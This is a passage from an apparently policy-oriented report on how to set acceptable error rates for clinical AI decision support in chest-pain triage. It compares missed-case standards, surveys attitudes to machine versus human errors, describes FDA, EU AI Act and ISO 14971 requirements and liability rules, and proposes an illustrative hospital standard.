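The most obvious replacement is to require that a program be no worse than current care. Suppose doctors miss 20 of 1,000 heart attacks: 14 among 700 men and six among 300 women, or 2% of each group. A program also misses 20, but two are in men and 18 are in women. The program meets the standard, although the missed-case rate for women has tripled to 6%. The standard also depends on how good current care is, so a hospital that misses 10% of heart attacks could adopt a program that misses 9%.

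A fixed missed-case limit avoids that second problem. The American College of Emergency Physicians' policy of 1–2% is roughly this kind of limit, although it counts cardiac events after discharge. But a fixed limit can keep a worse system in place. Suppose the limit is 1% of people with heart attacks, doctors miss 2%, and a new program would miss 1.5%. The hospital would have to reject the program and continue with the doctors, who miss five more of every 1,000 people with heart attacks. A limit on misses alone would also approve a program that flagged everyone.

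A third approach weights each error by its severity and adds up the results, so that false alarms count too. In the first table of this report, the HEART score missed four people and raised 499 false alarms. Suppose another program misses eight and raises 50. If one miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the HEART score's total is 899 and the other program's is 850, so the hospital should accept twice as many misses. If one miss is as bad as 130 false alarms, the totals are 1,019 and 1,090, and the HEART score is better, but nobody knows the right weight precisely enough to choose between 100 and 130.

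Weighting the misses themselves by years of life lost raises a harder problem, because many people would call the result age discrimination. If a missed heart attack takes 35 years of life from a 45-year-old and five from an 85-year-old, a program can reduce the total years lost by missing six of the older patients to catch one of the younger.

The last alternative comes from industrial safety. British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means making improvements until the next one would cost far more than it is worth. This addresses the fear that hospitals would treat an allowed error rate as an excuse, because meeting a number is never enough. But the rule sets no upper limit on risk. A small hospital with an old troponin test and one doctor at night might miss 8% of heart attacks and still comply, because it can't afford to do better. Outsiders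 would also struggle to check whether a hospital complied, since they would have to judge what it could have done.

The four standards can be combined. The error rate in current care can help set a fixed limit, and the weights given to different errors can help set a ceiling on false alarms. Hospitals that meet both can still have a duty to do what is practicable to reduce errors.

Anyone setting a limit also has to state whether it counts the program's errors or those of the program and clinician together. Tajima (2026) simulated the difference in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*. In the main model, an error reaches the patient when the program is wrong and the nurse relies on it. To keep such errors below 10%, the program has to be right at least 89% of the time when a novice uses it for complex tasks. By the same formula, about 81%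 is enough when a nurse with ten years' experience uses it for a simple task.

These percentages are only illustrative. Tajima used experiments in which members of the public predicted the outcomes of speed dates to estimate how people rely on programs, and had to assume the effect of nursing experience. In the main model, Tajima also assumed that nurses are always right when they ignore the program. Even so, the same program can be safe enough for one team and not for another.

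### Should a machine face a stricter limit than a person?

A radiology department in Copenhagen spent almost a year preparing to use a program that diagnoses knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, and the program misclassified the first patient. The team was surprised by how sceptical this made them. They then asked staff at a morning meeting what error rate they would accept for this diagnosis from human readers and from AI. The average answers from 44 people were 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023, *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*).

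The program had been wrong 13% of the time in an earlier test, and human readers in a research setting disagreed with experts 10–14% of the time. The program's error rate was well above the staff's average limit for it, while the similar rate for human readers was close to the staff's average limit for people.

The survey was small and concerned a condition that is not life-threatening, and its respondents included secretaries and administrators. Everyone answered the question about humans first. Lenskjold and colleagues excluded one person, who would have accepted errors 30% of the time from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person narrows the gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3, and the published figures suggest that the smaller gap could be due to chance.

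Other studies have found similar attitudes. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, participants were much more willing to forgive a radiologist than a program for missing a cancer, because they thought people naturally make mistakes and expected technology to work. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* reports a survey of 3,086 people in Germany, who accepted even fewer errors from algorithms than they believed the algorithms made.

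People may care less about who makes the decision when they can compare complete services. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, asked readers of a British eye charity's newsletter to rank ways of having their scans read. The options differed in error rate, speed, whether a human or AI read the scan first, and whether anyone checked the result. The error rate and the check mattered most to the 181 people who finished, and whether the first reader was human or AI made almost no difference.

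Adding a human check raised an option's score by 2.6 points and adding an AI check raised it by 2.4, while cutting the error rate from 20% to 5% raised it by only 1.8. Respondents may have assumed that a check catches most errors, but there is little reason to expect this from the experiments on human review. About half of those who started the survey did not finish it, and the participants were unusually well educated, so other patients may feel differently.

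There are good reasons for treating machines more strictly. Two of the Swedish women pointed out that a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage, while a program can repeat its error everywhere. If 20 hospitals together see 10,000 heart attacks a year, a faulty update that raises the missed-case rate from 1% to 2% adds 100 missed cases a year. Holding anyone to account is also harder. A hospital can question a doctor about a decision and retrain them, but it may not be able to find out why a neural network cleared a patient, or whether the developer, the hospital or the reviewer should have noticed the error.

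Sharing a program also has advantages, because hospitals can pool their data and detect a fault much sooner than any of them could alone, and a developer can correct it for all of them at once. On opacity, Mazurowski (2021) argues in *Do We Expect More from Radiology AI than from Radiologists?* that people can't explain their own decisions well either. Since the aim is an accurate reading, Mazurowski would have similar expectations of AI and radiologists, and a healthy mistrust of both.

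The strongest argument against a stricter limit is that it harms patients who have to wait for a better system. Suppose doctors in those 20 hospitals miss 2% of heart attacks and would miss 1.5% with a program's help. If machines had to meet a 1% limit, the hospitals would reject the program and miss 50 more heart attacks a year than they would with it. But this argument assumes that the program reduces misses in daily use, which developers have seldom shown.

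A hospital can address both concerns by setting the same limit on harm for people and machines but requiring more evidence that a machine meets it. The limit is the same because a missed heart attack is just as bad for the patient whoever misses it. It is reasonable to test a program on more patients before relying on it, and to monitor it more closely afterwards, because years of training and supervised work already provide some of the evidence about a doctor, and a doctor's mistakes reach fewer people.

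### What US regulators require

No US rule sets a maximum error rate for diagnostic software. The main question in law is whether a program counts as a medical device, in which case the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that the agency issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions a program must meet to escape that definition:

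- It does not analyse a medical image or a signal such as an ECG.
- It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision, and does not replace or direct their judgement.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for its advice, so that they do not rely mainly on the program.

Under the last condition, human review is a reason not to regulate software. The FDA therefore excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions from this exemption, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the advice. It adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. The guidance gives the following results for chest pain.

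| Program | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Network that reads ECGs | Device | Analyses a signal |
| Wearable that detects heart attacks | Device | Analyses signals for an urgent diagnosis |
| Program that predicts a cardiac event within 24 hours | Device | Supports an urgent decision |
| Program that predicts future cardiac events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | Not urgent, and a professional considers the result |
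| Program that advises patients about symptoms | Device | The user is not a health professional |
| HEART score calculator for doctors | Unclear | Predicts events over several weeks, but doctors use it to decide within hours |

The HEART score is hard to classify because the FDA has not said when a decision is "time-critical", as Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The law firm adds that the guidance offers little to developers of tools for patients. The FDA states that these tools are devices but refers developers to its other policies, under which it chooses not to enforce the rules for some of them. The definition of a device also depends on intended use, so a company's description of its product matters. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment therefore has some legal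 weight.

The FDA's view of urgent decisions fits the evidence that people find it quicker to agree than to check. The agency is more optimistic about less urgent decisions. It recommends describing a program's data, methods and known weaknesses so that professionals can judge the advice for themselves, but in the experiments described earlier, explanations did little to protect doctors from wrong predictions.

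Even devices are usually judged by comparison. Most moderate-risk devices reach the US market after their makers show that they are at least as safe and effective as a similar product already on sale. This is a "no worse than" standard that uses another product, instead of current care, as the baseline. It has the same flaw, because if the older product misses many heart attacks, the newer one may too.

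### What European law requires, and when

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, "remain aware" of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

These duties concern what reviewers are able to do, but the article does not require them to catch any particular share of errors. Awareness may not help much, since a warning only partly protected people in the tissue-image experiments. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, the article requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing. It has no such rule for diagnosis. Another article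 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number.

Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the start date for high-risk AI in regulated products at 2 August 2028. The date was previously 2 August 2027, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The Act also lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk, and the rules for that list apply from 2 December 2027, so triage software may have to comply by then.

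If a system is on the market before the rules start to apply to it, they generally cover it only after its design changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The rules could change again before they take effect. The same regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives the Commission until 2 August 2027 to specify which of the Act's duties can be limited because other product laws, such as those on medical devices, already give equal protection. Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

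### Risk management under ISO 14971

Device makers in both markets commonly follow ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm, so a count of errors alone does not measure it. The manufacturer lists the ways its product could hurt someone, estimates each risk, reduces it, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable given the benefits. After the product goes on sale, the manufacturer has to collect information from users and revise these judgements.

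The standard requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level is acceptable. Two companies could therefore follow it properly and set different limits on missed cases for the same kind of program.

ISO 14971 also ranks the ways of reducing risk. Manufacturers should first try to make the design safe, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings and training. In a chest pain program, a built-in rule that no one can be cleared without a second troponin result is part of the design. An instruction that "a clinician must review all results" belongs in the last and weakest category, yet developers often present it as the main safeguard.

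### Who is liable when a doctor follows or rejects advice?

Under US malpractice law, a doctor is generally liable only if they failed to act as a reasonably competent doctor would have in the same circumstances and that failure caused the injury. There is little case law on AI advice, so predicting its effect in court is partly guesswork, but the general rule gives some guidance.

Suppose a program wrongly rules out a heart attack, and the doctor agrees and sends the patient home. If the ECG showed obvious ST elevation, the program's answer would be a poor excuse, because a competent doctor would have looked at the tracing. If the ECG and both troponin results were normal and most colleagues would have done the same, the doctor was probably not negligent.

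Doctors have a legal incentive to accept alarms and doubt clearances. If a doctor rejects an alarm that turns out to be correct, the alarm stays in the record and a lawyer will ask why the doctor ignored it. Rejecting a correct clearance usually leads to more tests, and patients seldom sue over a night in hospital. This incentive reduces missed cases, but it also leads doctors to let false alarms stand even when they have good grounds to cancel them.

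The hospital may be liable as the doctor's employer, or for choosing or maintaining the software badly. Claims against developers have been less certain in the United States, where courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. A new European Union product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, an injured patient will have to show that the program was defective and caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. A doctor's failure to notice the error does not reduce what the developer owes the patient.

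The directive still leaves courts to decide when a diagnostic program is defective. If every missed heart attack counted as a defect, developers would face a zero-error standard. A published error limit would give courts a more realistic standard to consult, though it would not bind them.

### A specimen standard for chest pain

The table shows what such a limit could look like for a program that helps doctors decide who can go home. It covers a network of 20 hospitals that together see 10,000 heart attacks a year. All the numbers are illustrative, and patients as well as doctors would need to agree on a real standard.

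| Part of the standard | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults with chest pain in an emergency department whose first ECG does not call for immediate treatment. Approval covers one version of the software and one troponin test. |
| Missed case | A patient whom the program and doctor together send home, and who was having a heart attack or has one within 30 days. |
| Missed-case limit | Below 2% of people with heart attacks, with 95% confidence. |
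| False-alarm ceiling | The hospital keeps at most 40% of people without a heart attack for more tests after the second troponin result. |
| Subgroups | Missed-case rate below 4%, with 95% confidence, for women, men, people over 75 and people who arrive within three hours of the first symptoms. |
| Review | A doctor who has seen the patient, the ECG and the troponin values judges first. Anyone may escalate, but cancelling an alarm takes a new test. |
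| Errors with a limit of zero | Clearing a patient without the required troponin samples, or with another test's cut-offs. |
| Suspension | At least 36 missed cases across the network in three months, or any change to the software or troponin test until the hospitals have retested it. An error with a limit of zero suspends use at that hospital until staff have fixed the cause. |

The 2% limit is based on current care, in which doctors send home roughly 1.5% to 2.3% of people with heart attacks. If 10% of patients in a trial were having a heart attack, the trial would need about 10,000 patients to include 1,000 heart attacks. To pass, the program and its reviewers could miss at most 12 of those 1,000. If their true miss rate were 2%, they would have about a 4% chance of passing by luck.

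The confidence requirement can also reject a combination that might be better than the care it would replace. A combination with a true rate of 0.9% would pass 88% of the time, but one with a rate of 1.5% would pass only 27% of the time. A hospital could lower that risk by testing more patients, but patients would then wait longer for a program that might help them.

The false-alarm ceiling prevents a program from passing by flagging everyone. The HEART score alone would fail because it flags 55% of people without the disease, while the two troponin samples in the study of 1,320 patients left 28% uncleared. The ceiling also protects staff from choosing software that gives more false alarms than they will tolerate in use. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a British study of a program that prioritises chest X-rays, radiologists and radiographers said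 beforehand that they preferred false alarms to missed cases. After using the program, they found it too sensitive, and few considered the number of false alarms acceptable.

If a third of the 1,000 heart attacks were in women, the hospital could miss at most seven of those 333 and still meet the 4% limit for women. This limit is looser than the overall one because the groups are smaller. Some groups, such as people with pacemakers, are too small to check even against the looser limit. The program should not clear people in these groups until there is enough evidence, so doctors would have to assess them without the program.

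Pooling data across the network makes monitoring much faster. The 20 hospitals see about 2,500 heart attacks a quarter. If the true missed-case rate is 0.9%, they would reach 36 misses in a quarter by chance only about once in 50 years. If the rate rises to 2%, they have a 98% chance of reaching 36 in a quarter. The single hospital described earlier had only about an even chance of noticing a similar rise in a year. These figures again assume that the hospitals learn of every miss.

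Staff should investigate every missed case, even when the total is far below 36. They should also lower the limit when a better test makes fewer misses possible, so that the limit does not become an excuse for misses, as supporters of a zero standard fear.

Suspending the program has risks too, because patients then depend on whatever care replaces it. A trigger of 36 misses in 2,500 heart attacks is a miss rate of 1.4%, slightly below the rate in current care, so the hospitals could sometimes suspend a program that was still missing fewer heart attacks than their doctors would alone. The doctors may also have lost some skill by then, so the hospitals would need to measure regularly how many cases doctors miss without the program to know whether suspending it would make patients safer.
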